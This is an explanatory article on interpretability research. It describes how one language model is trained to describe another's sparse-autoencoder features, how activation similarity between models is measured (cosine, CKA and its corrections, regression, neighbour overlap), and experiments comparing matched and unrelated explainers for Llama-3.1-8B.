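# Activation similarity between language models and its effect on using one model to explain another's features

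## How one language model is made to describe another's features

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, called vectors, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In one method, they feed a vector from inside one model to a second model, which they train to describe in words what the vector represents. The model under study is the target model, and the one that writes the description is the explainer model. (Papers also call the target a donor or subject model, and the explainer a verbalizer, decoder or oracle.) The explainer usually starts as a copy of the target, and this is called self-explanation. In cross-model explanation, the two are different models, so the explainer has to interpret vectors that encode information in another model's format. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch worsens the explanations. The question matters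 in practice because a small explainer that could describe a large target would save a great deal of computing.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used throughout this research, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. The larger Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation.

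The layers do not start afresh each time. Each one reads a running vector and adds something to it, and this running vector, one per token, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where the attention block moves information between tokens, the MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the running vector with the attention block's output already in it. The vector that the model looks up for a word, before any layer has run, is simply the residual stream in its first state. So there is a natural place to put a foreign vector: where a word's vector would have gone.

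Most of the difficulties described later arise because nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream. In principle, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. Two models trained separately might therefore hold much the same information about a sentence without any coordinate representing the same thing in both.

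A feature, in the sense that matters here, is a direction in activation space that responds to some recognisable property of the text. Take a direction $v$ at some layer of the target and compute its inner product with the activation at every token of a large body of text:

$$a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x),\, v\rangle$$

Here $x$ is the text and $t$ is the token's position in it. If the result is large on Tokyo, NYC and Paris and small nearly everywhere else, a fair description of $v$ is "city names". The example comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and most of what follows is based on that paper's procedure. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if pushing the activation along it also changes the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. A description like "city names" covers only which inputs activate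 the direction.

Why directions, when single neurons would be simpler? Because a single neuron often responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers instead look for useful directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$, and training minimises

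$$\lVert h - \mathrm{dec}(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{enc}(h)$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features in use, which drives most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each feature in the dictionary has its own direction in the target's activation space. The SAEs that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or about 131,000 for each layer.

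An SAE produces unlabeled directions, far too many for people to label by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the number of directions in the public SAEs for two mid-sized Gemma 2 models in the tens of millions, and expected hundreds of millions or more for the largest open models of the time.

### Reading excerpts and reading vectors

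One language model can name another's features in two different ways, and similarity between the models is relevant to only one of them.

The older method relies on text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, took passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active, marked each token with the neuron's activation value, and had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Later work uses much the same method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B as the explainer and gave it ten excerpts from each third of a feature's activation range. In the city example, the explainer would receive a sentence with a high number beside "Tokyo" and zeros beside the neighbouring words. A person could do the same job from the same marked text. Neither would be given the 4,096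 numbers that make up the feature's direction, so the way the target model arranges its activations does not affect the task.

In the newer method, researchers insert the feature's vector into the explainer as if it were a word, without any excerpts. Anything the explainer writes about that particular feature has to come from the vector, so the explainer must be able to interpret the target's activation space. If its own space is laid out differently, that could make its explanations worse.

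The newer method still depends on the older one for its training data. Li and colleagues took their known descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which language models wrote each feature's label from text excerpts that activate it, so any errors in those labels carry over into the training set.

### From vector to description

Li and colleagues begin with a feature direction $v$ from layer $\ell$ of the target's residual stream. If the explainer's vectors have a different length, they convert $v$ to the right width with a linear projection $\Pi_\ell$, a separate matrix for each target layer. Projecting vectors from Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.1-70B takes a matrix with 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 33.5 million entries per layer. Training can start from random values or from a matrix fitted to bring the target's activations close to the explainer's for the same text. Models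 with vectors of the same width can still lay them out differently. Li and colleagues list Qwen3-8B among the explainers that need a projection because of a size mismatch, although their appendix gives it the same 4,096 dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B.

The converted vector is inserted at the explainer's embedding layer, where a word's vector would normally enter, with a placeholder token on each side. The surrounding words form a question, phrased in one of several ways, about what the vector means at layer $\ell$. The explainer's continuation of this text is the description. In early trials, Li and colleagues also tried vectors from parts of the target outside the residual stream, and the explainers did badly with them. They suspect that a vector has to be inserted into the same type of location it came from, which would be consistent with these results, since the embedding layer belongs to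 the residual stream.

An explainer fresh from ordinary training has never met such a vector in a word's place. So Li and colleagues fine-tune it on features whose descriptions they already have, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p(d_v \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big]$$

where $d_v$ is the known description of $v$ and $p$ is the probability the explainer assigns to it, given the projected vector and its layer. The probability of a description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. Suppose the label is "city names" and the explainer, with the vector in place, gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8. The product is 0.4 and the loss is $-\ln 0.4$, about 0.92. Training nudges the weights so that the product rises, and where there is a projection its entries change along with the explainer's weights.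 With an identical explainer and target the projection drops out and $v$ goes in as it stands.

The target model stays frozen throughout, so even in self-explanation, a modified copy of the model describes the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term "self-explanation" in this looser sense.

The layer number in the formula has little effect on the explainer's output. Li and colleagues removed it from 100 test prompts and compared the first ten tokens of output with the originals, and 77.3% still matched. With a false layer number, 75.2% did. They read this as a hint that SAE features from different layers occupy roughly similar spaces, at least for the explainer.

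### From untrained patching to trained explainers

The procedure grew out of experiments that involved no training. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) started from the fact that a language model can repeat or summarise any message in its prompt, and asked whether that message could be an activation. They ran the model on a text and took out one activation. They then ran the same model on a short prompt containing five placeholders and a request to repeat the previous message. At the third layer, they overwrote each placeholder's vector with the activation, then let the model continue writing. It is not obvious that an activation from a late layer should make sense at the third. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the layers share something like a common format because they all add to the same residual stream.

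SelfIE also reports a difficulty that persists in the field. Once a model begins a sentence, it tends to continue with words that usually come next, even if the activation does not contain that information. If the description says that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, the activation may have held all of that or only "Mount Everest". SelfIE therefore scores each word by how much its probability drops when the activation is absent from the prompt, so words the model would have produced anyway get low scores.

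Untrained patching is fragile. Barez and colleagues point out that the inserted vector can push the model into states unlike any that occurred in training. Information also gets lost or distorted in the process. The result also depends on the vector's length. When Li and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline, they inserted each vector at five scales, from its natural length to fifty times that, and kept the best of the five descriptions.

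Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, responded by training the explainer, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about activations. They compare this to how models learn to answer questions about images. The target model processes a prompt containing an instruction, such as to sound triumphant and hubristic in the next reply. The researchers store the activations, pair them with a question about how the assistant will write and the correct answer, and fine-tune the decoder on many such triples.

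Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and a task of guessing the words just before or after the activation. They changed the insertion as well. Overwriting the placeholder made activations grow excessively during training, so after the explainer's second layer they add the foreign vector to what is already there:

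$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Rescaling the foreign vector $v_i$ to the length of the explainer's activation $h_i$ preserves the vector's direction and removes the need to tune its scale. Rescaling does not correct for a direction that represents different things in the target model and the explainer.

### How researchers score a description

Two scores recur in this literature, and they measure different things.

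In the first, a language model acts as judge and compares the new description with a reference label. Li and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to rate each pair from 1 to 5, then convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. In one worked example from the judge's instructions, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" and "references to music" are rated 4. The judge is to choose 5 when in doubt between 4 and 5. To check the judge, a person compared 100 pairs of outputs and picked the better one in each. The judge and the person agreed fully on 64 pairs and directly contradicted each other on three. Agreement was 81.25% when near-misses were given partial credit.

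The simulator score needs no reference label. It goes back to Bills and colleagues. A further language model, the simulator, receives a text and the description but not the feature, and predicts how strongly the feature should respond at each token. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,\ell,t),\ \hat a(x,t,d)\big)\big]$$

Given the description "city names" and a sentence about a flight from Tokyo to Paris, the simulator should predict peaks at "Tokyo" and "Paris". If the real feature peaks there too, the description scores well. This score also works for whole activations, which nobody has labeled, because any direction has real activations to compare with.

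A description that is too broad can still earn a high correlation, though. In an example from the research group EleutherAI, a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word stop", a simulator that marks every "stop" can still score well. In tests by Li and colleagues, Neuronpedia's own labels average 43.3 out of 100 on the simulator score, so a trained explainer that scores in the forties does about as well as the labels it learned from.

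The judge scores descriptions against reference labels, so faults in the labels can make the scores wrong. Li and colleagues manually checked 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and found that only about 27% were real errors by the explainer. In 43.5% the reference label was wrong or too vague, and in 11% the judge had made a mistake. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as responding to phrases that mark a contrast, but scored zero because the label was about "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes".

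The remaining 18% were features that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, too rarely for anyone to characterise well. Li and colleagues count these as forgivable explainer errors, which brings the explainer's share to about 45%. The exercise examined only descriptions that scored zero, so it could not find those that scored well because they matched a bad label. An explainer trained on such labels is likely to produce some. Absolute judge scores are therefore rough. Comparisons between explainers on the same features are more reliable, because all the explainers are scored against the same bad labels.

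Disagreement about cross-model explanation begins with such comparisons. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, would match the explainer to the target, because an outside model must learn an extra alignment that a model explaining its own activation space does not need. Others would train a map from the target's space into the explainer's so that an unrelated model can explain the target's features. A separate group, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), warns in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that even a fluent, correct description may come from the explainer's own knowledge.

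## How the similarity of two models' activations is measured

All sides in this disagreement appeal to how similar two models' activations are. But researchers measure similarity in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, even in a toy example.

Suppose model A turns three inputs into the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and model B turns the same inputs into (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. The distances and angles between the vectors are the same in both models, so B's vectors contain all the information in A's. Since the residual stream has no preferred axes, the activations of two real models could also differ by a rotation.

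### Comparing the coordinates as they stand

The simplest measure multiplies matching coordinates. Li and colleagues run the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ and the target $\mathcal{M}$ on the same text, take both activations at the same layer and token, and average the dot products:

$$s_{\mathrm{dot}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,t}\big[\langle h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t}(x),\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}(x)\rangle\big]$$

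In the toy example, all three dot products are zero (the last is (−1 × 1) + (−1 × −1)), so A and B are not at all similar by this measure.

As written, the formula gives higher values to longer vectors. Li and colleagues report percentages, so presumably they first scaled the vectors to length one, which turns the dot product into the cosine of the angle between them. A transformer's activations also tend to lie in a narrow cone, so they share a large average vector, and a shared offset like this can inflate cosines. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average before computing any cosines between words. In the toy example, adding (10, 10) to all six vectors raises the average cosine between A and B from 0 to 0.997, even though the offset carries no information about the inputs. Two models with a common ancestor could easily share an offset,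 and the formula above does not remove it.

Li and colleagues also use a measure based on the target's SAE features. They take a feature direction $v$, compute its inner product with each model's activations along a text, and correlate the two sequences:

$$s_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid v}\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle,\ \langle h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle\big)\Big]$$

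The notation $x\mid v$ means that the texts are those on which the feature is most active. A high score means that $v$ picks out the same tokens in both models. Constant offsets and differences in overall scale don't affect a correlation, but a rotation can change it. If the three toy inputs are successive tokens and $v$ is (1, 0), the sequence is 1, 0, −1 in model A and 0, −1, 1 in model B, and the correlation is −0.5. For (0, 1) it is +0.5, so the average over the two directions is zero again. The direction (0, 1) in model B responds exactly as (1, 0) does in model A, but the formula doesn't detect this match because it applies the same $v$ to both models.

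Both measures therefore test whether two models use the same axes. This test is useful when the explainer receives the target's vectors unchanged, but less useful when a trained projection can rotate the axes. Qwen3-8B scores close to zero against Llama-3.1-8B on both measures, but a perfectly rotated copy of Llama's space could score just as low. Comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B require a projection before any dot product, so the score also depends on the projection's quality.

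### Centred kernel alignment

One way to remove the axes from the comparison is to compare the inputs with each other inside each model, and only then compare the two models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works like this. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Put one model's activations for $n$ inputs into a matrix $X$, with one row per input, put the other model's into $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. The matrix $XX^\top$ then lists the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model. Linear CKA is

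$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In other words, CKA is the cosine between two tables of similarities. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so the models may have vectors of different lengths. In the toy example the columns already average zero, and both models give the same table:

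$$XX^\top = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

CKA is therefore exactly 1, for the same vectors whose dot products were all zero.

CKA stays the same if a model's space is rotated or all its activations are multiplied by one number, but it changes if some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the measure to be sensitive to such stretching because networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on which directions are large. To test CKA, they trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different starting points and looked for each layer's closest match in the other networks. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% for one form of canonical correlation analysis, a method unaffected by any invertible linear map.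 All the measures passed the same test on transformers, so it gives less reason to prefer CKA for those models.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values have no intuitive interpretation, so it is hard to say what a CKA of 0.4 means. There are also several versions of CKA, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that they give different values on the same data. One version reports an angle, so a perfect match scores 0 instead of 1.

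### Why small samples inflate CKA, and two corrections

Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. A table of their similarities has large entries on the diagonal, where each input meets itself, and small entries elsewhere. Two such tables resemble each other because of their diagonals, even if the vectors have nothing to do with each other. The effect is strongest when the inputs are few relative to the dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices with $n$ rows and with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns, which simplifies to

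$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_2+n+1}}$$

For two models with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this comes to 0.80. With 100,000 inputs it falls to 0.04. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the inflation does occur in practice. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. When they shuffled the scans so they no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA barely dropped. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), shuffling and added noise raised CKA.

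Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. It sets the diagonal entries of each table to zero and replaces every other entry $a_{ij}$ with

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,\ell} a_{k\ell}$$

before taking the same ratio as before. Scores can now run from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score about zero, as the shuffled scans did. (With only three inputs every entry comes out as zero, so the toy example has no debiased score.)

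A permutation test corrects for chance in any measure, not just CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compute the real score $s$ and then shuffle one model's rows, so that its activation for one text sits opposite the other model's activation for a different text. They recompute the score and repeat this $K$ times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge s\}}{K+1}$$

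With 200 shuffles, the number they use in their simulations, the lowest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. They also define a calibrated score

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that chance exceeds about 5% of the time. If the raw CKA is 0.60 and $\tau$ is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. After this correction, most of the apparent growth of CKA with model size in comparisons between language and vision models disappeared.

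The permutation test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same document are not. Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffles of grouped data must preserve the groups. A low p-value means only that the similarity exceeds chance, and with enough text, even a very weak similarity can produce one.

### Fitting a map from one model to the other

A more direct approach is to try to build the translation. Linear regression looks for the matrix $W$ that best predicts one model's activations from the other's, and reports the share of variance it explains:

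$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert X - YW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

In the toy example, $W$ is the rotation back by 90 degrees. It recovers model A's activations exactly, so $R^2$ is 1, and CKA and fitted maps agree here. Both test whether two models share a structure that a map could recover, whatever axes each uses.

Ridge regression and Procrustes fits are stricter than plain regression. Ridge regression penalizes large entries in $W$, while a Procrustes fit allows only rotations and reflections, so it cannot stretch one direction to match another. Li and colleagues place no such restriction on their pretrained projection, so plain regression is the most relevant of the three for their purposes.

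A flexible map can fit noise. If $Y$ has 4,096 coordinates and full rank on 4,000 inputs or fewer, some $W$ reproduces any $X$ perfectly, even random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. The remedy is to fit the map on some texts and score it on others.

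The $R^2$ of a regression also depends on which model is the input. Suppose model C keeps only the first coordinate of model A. A predicts C perfectly, but C explains only 62.5% of the variance in A. A single $R^2$ between a small explainer and a large target is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which model was the input.

A low error does not show that the second model can use the translated vectors. To test this with model stitching, researchers run the early layers of one model, pass the result through a fitted map into the later layers of another, and measure how well the combination performs a task. Cross-model explanation is a closely related test, but a good result may reflect the explainer's fine-tuning as well as the similarity of the two models.

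### Counting shared neighbours

The last kind of measure discards distances and keeps only their order. For each input, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many appear on both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

A rotation preserves distances, so models A and B agree completely on each input's nearest neighbours. The score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, which is just under 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. This chance score does not grow with the number of dimensions in the vectors, which is why Gröger and colleagues found that calibration made little difference to the measure.

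Neighbour overlap is more permissive than CKA. If two models rank all distances in the same order, but one stretches long distances much more than short ones, their neighbour lists are identical but CKA falls below 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that, in general, such a consistent distortion lowers CKA directly, whereas small scattered errors lower it only in proportion to their square. Gröger and colleagues saw something similar in their vision and language models, whose neighbour lists agreed but whose distances did not. High overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear projection will work, because a linear projection cannot undo this uneven stretching. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a compromise called CKNNA, which computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models.

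### How a high CKA can hide a missing feature

For explaining features, the most serious weakness of CKA is that strong directions dominate it. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula in terms of principal directions, the directions along which the activations vary most:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda^X_i \lambda^Y_j \langle u^X_i, u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

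Each $u_i$ is the pattern across the inputs along one direction, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along it. Suppose two models share one strong pattern, with $\lambda = 100$, and each also has a thousand weak patterns, with $\lambda = 1$, that the other lacks. CKA is then $10{,}000/11{,}000$, or 0.91. Yet a linear map from one model to the other explains only $100/1{,}100$ of the variance, about 9%, and an explainer could not recover a feature along one of the weak patterns.

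Many SAE features are likely to be in that position. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 adds very little variance, so its absence from the other model would hardly change the score. Kornblith and colleagues saw a related effect in networks that sort images into ten classes. Two networks shared only about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer, which has 64 units. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) confirms that CKA can miss meaningful differences in the weaker directions. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which CKA stayed high even after researchers had removed enough principal components from a network's activations to reduce accuracy by more than 15%.

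*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that high linear CKA implies high similarity under ridge and Procrustes fits. But the 0.91 in the example above is not high enough, and the more weak patterns there are, the closer to 1 CKA must be. A low CKA is not conclusive either, because copying a neuron many times and dividing its output weight among the copies gives that neuron more weight in the score without changing the network's function. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplication alone can drive the CKA of two networks with the same function towards zero. A better test of whether a particular feature has a counterpart would be to predict its activations from the other model's activations, on text not used for the fit.

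### Layers, tokenizers and very large coordinates

Before computing any of these scores, researchers have to decide which layers to compare. Qwen3-8B has four more layers than Llama-3.1-8B, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they paired the layers for the dot product. Researchers can match layers by relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 18 of 36, or they can try every pair and report the best. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have 2,560 possible pairs, and the highest of 2,560 scores will look high even if all of them are due to chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs in the same way at every layer, taking the best pair again, and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adopts the same procedure.

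Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a similar problem. If "Tokyo" is one token for one model and two for another, the models' activations for it can't be compared token by token. Schiekiera and colleagues average the activations of all the tokens that overlap a word's characters, which gives one vector per word in every model. Gröger and colleagues average over the whole text. Averaging blurs features that respond to a single token, and it blurs them more over a whole text than over a word.

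A few coordinates also have enormous values. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activations in 24 models from eight families, all run on the same 5,000 texts. The study was motivated by storing activations at low precision, but its results also matter for similarity scores. The table gives the largest value at a representative location in each of several models, beside the median size of the coordinates in the same vector.

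| Model | Largest coordinate | Median coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 122 |
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 |

The largest and smallest peak activations among the 24 models differ by a factor of about 5,700. Peaks usually grow with model size within a family, but the differences between families are much larger, so size alone does not explain the range. In 22 of the models, the overall maximum was in the residual stream, which is also where explainers get their vectors. The survey did not include Llama models.

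If the other 4,095 coordinates of the Qwen3-8B vector in the table were all of median size, the largest one would make up more than 99.9% of the squared length, and any dot product or distance would depend almost entirely on it. When a map fitted by regression predicts such a vector, a 1% error on the largest coordinate adds about three quarters as much squared error as setting all the others to zero. The map can therefore explain nearly all the variance and still lose most of what the vector represents.

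CKA is unaffected by differences in overall scale between model families, but a single extreme input can greatly raise or lower it. If the same token produces a huge activation in both models, that token dominates the comparison and CKA approaches 1, even if the models agree little on the other tokens. If the token produces a huge activation in only one model, CKA can fall sharply. The 2023 survey describes a case in which moving one input's vector in one of two identical sets of activations reduced CKA almost to zero.

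The choice of layers affects this too. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 the peaks jump in the early or middle layers and stay high, while in Gemma they build up gradually. Comparing layers at the same relative depth can therefore pair a Qwen2.5 layer that has extreme values with a Gemma layer whose peaks are still modest. A simple safeguard is to recompute the similarity score without the largest coordinates and the tokens that produce them, and to distrust the original score if the new one is very different.

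## The case for an explainer that matches its target

Similarity scores are only indirect evidence about whether one model can explain another's features. Li and colleagues tested this directly by giving several explainers the same training data about the same target and comparing their descriptions. They based the test on what they call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If this hypothesis is right, anyone who wants a good explainer should start from a copy of the target.

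### One target and five explainers

The target was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues trained on its labeled SAE features from 31 of the 32 layers. (Neuronpedia had none for the remaining layer.) They held back 50 features per layer for testing, 1,550 in total. They also wanted each explainer to differ from the target in as few ways as possible, so that they could separate the effects of training, size and architecture. They chose five:

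- Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself.
- Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, which has the same architecture but lacks the later model's extra training on long and multilingual texts.
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the target after further training to follow instructions in a chat.
- Llama-3.1-70B, which had much the same training as the target but is almost nine times as large.
- Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, Alibaba, with four more layers. It learned from about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, against 15 trillion tokens for Llama.

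In the main comparison, the projections for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B started from random values.

Besides the held-out features, Li and colleagues tested the explainers on two kinds of vector that were absent from the training data. One was the whole activation at a token of ordinary web text. The other was the difference between the activations for two sentences with different subjects, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". This difference isolates the effect of changing the subject. Neither kind has reference labels, so only the simulator score applies to them.

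Two baselines do not use a trained explainer. The nearest-neighbour baseline copies the label of the training feature whose vector has the largest inner product with the new vector. The SelfIE baseline uses Llama-3.1-8B without training it to explain features, and is scored on the best of its five descriptions. All scores below are out of 100.

| Explainer | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Whole activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
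|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (random projection) | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On held-out features, the judge scores of the three 8B Llama models differ by less than a point, which is within the noise. So an explainer closely related to the target has the same advantage as an exact copy. This supports a looser version of the hypothesis than the one Li and colleagues state.

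Qwen3-8B trails the self-explainer by only six points on the judge score. It comfortably beats both baselines, and its simulator score is less than three points below that of Neuronpedia's labels. Qwen could be adequate for someone who only wanted labels for more features from the same SAEs.

The 70B model is the most capable of the five overall but scores lowest, at 63.9. Its training put it at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it only with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small additions to them. LoRA barely changed the self-explainer's judge score (76.0, against 76.2 with full fine-tuning). In the 70B model, however, it also restricted training of the projection to low-rank updates, which can alter a large matrix in only a few directions. Much of the projection's random matrix therefore stayed random, and the low score may reflect the projection more than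 the model's size.

### Why the gap widens on whole activations

On whole activations, the self-explainer scores 49.7, Qwen3-8B 21.1 and Llama-3.1-70B 12.6. Both explainers with projections now score below both baselines. An untrained copy of Llama, given five attempts, scores about twice as high as Qwen, which was trained on millions of labeled features. Copying the nearest label, which requires no language model, also beats Qwen by a wide margin. The same pattern holds for activation differences.

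Li and colleagues attribute the differences between explainers to activation similarity, but they do not explain why the gap grows so much on these vectors. The way the projection learns suggests a likely reason. In terms of SAE features, a whole activation is

$$h = \sum_i z_i v_i + r$$

where $r$ is whatever the SAE fails to capture. The projection is linear, so the explainer receives

$$\Pi_\ell h = \sum_i z_i\, \Pi_\ell v_i + \Pi_\ell r$$

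The explainer is trained only on single projected features $\Pi_\ell v_i$, with no labels for $\Pi_\ell r$. If the projection distorts every feature slightly, the explainer may still recognise each one alone, but the distortions can add up when an input contains dozens of features.

The self-explainer isn't fine-tuned on whole activations either, but its layers processed mixtures like these throughout its original training, and it needs no projection. Much of its ability seems to come from before fine-tuning, since the copy without fine-tuning already scores 43.3 and fine-tuning on features adds only about six points.

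Experiments within a single model support this account. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) trained maps of different sizes to convert a model's vectors into inputs that the same model could describe. A full matrix with 16.8 million entries, trained on SAE features, reached a loss of 0.64 on the features it had seen but 1.74 on new ones. They compare it to a lookup table. A full matrix also did worse than a much smaller map when both were trained on vectors for encyclopedia topics and tested on SAE features. Its descriptions were accurate enough to reproduce the feature's response 22.1% of the time, compared with 39.3% for a map of only 4,097 numbers.

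A matched explainer can use the small map, or no map at all. An unrelated explainer needs something like the full matrix to rearrange the whole space, which adds a risk of memorising. For the 70B model, fitting the matrix to ordinary activations beforehand recovers part of the loss, as expected if the projection is a large part of the problem.

### Learning from fewer labels

Matching also reduces the number of labels an explainer needs. Li and colleagues repeated the training with 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set. The self-explainer still reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% and the nearest-neighbour baseline 55%.

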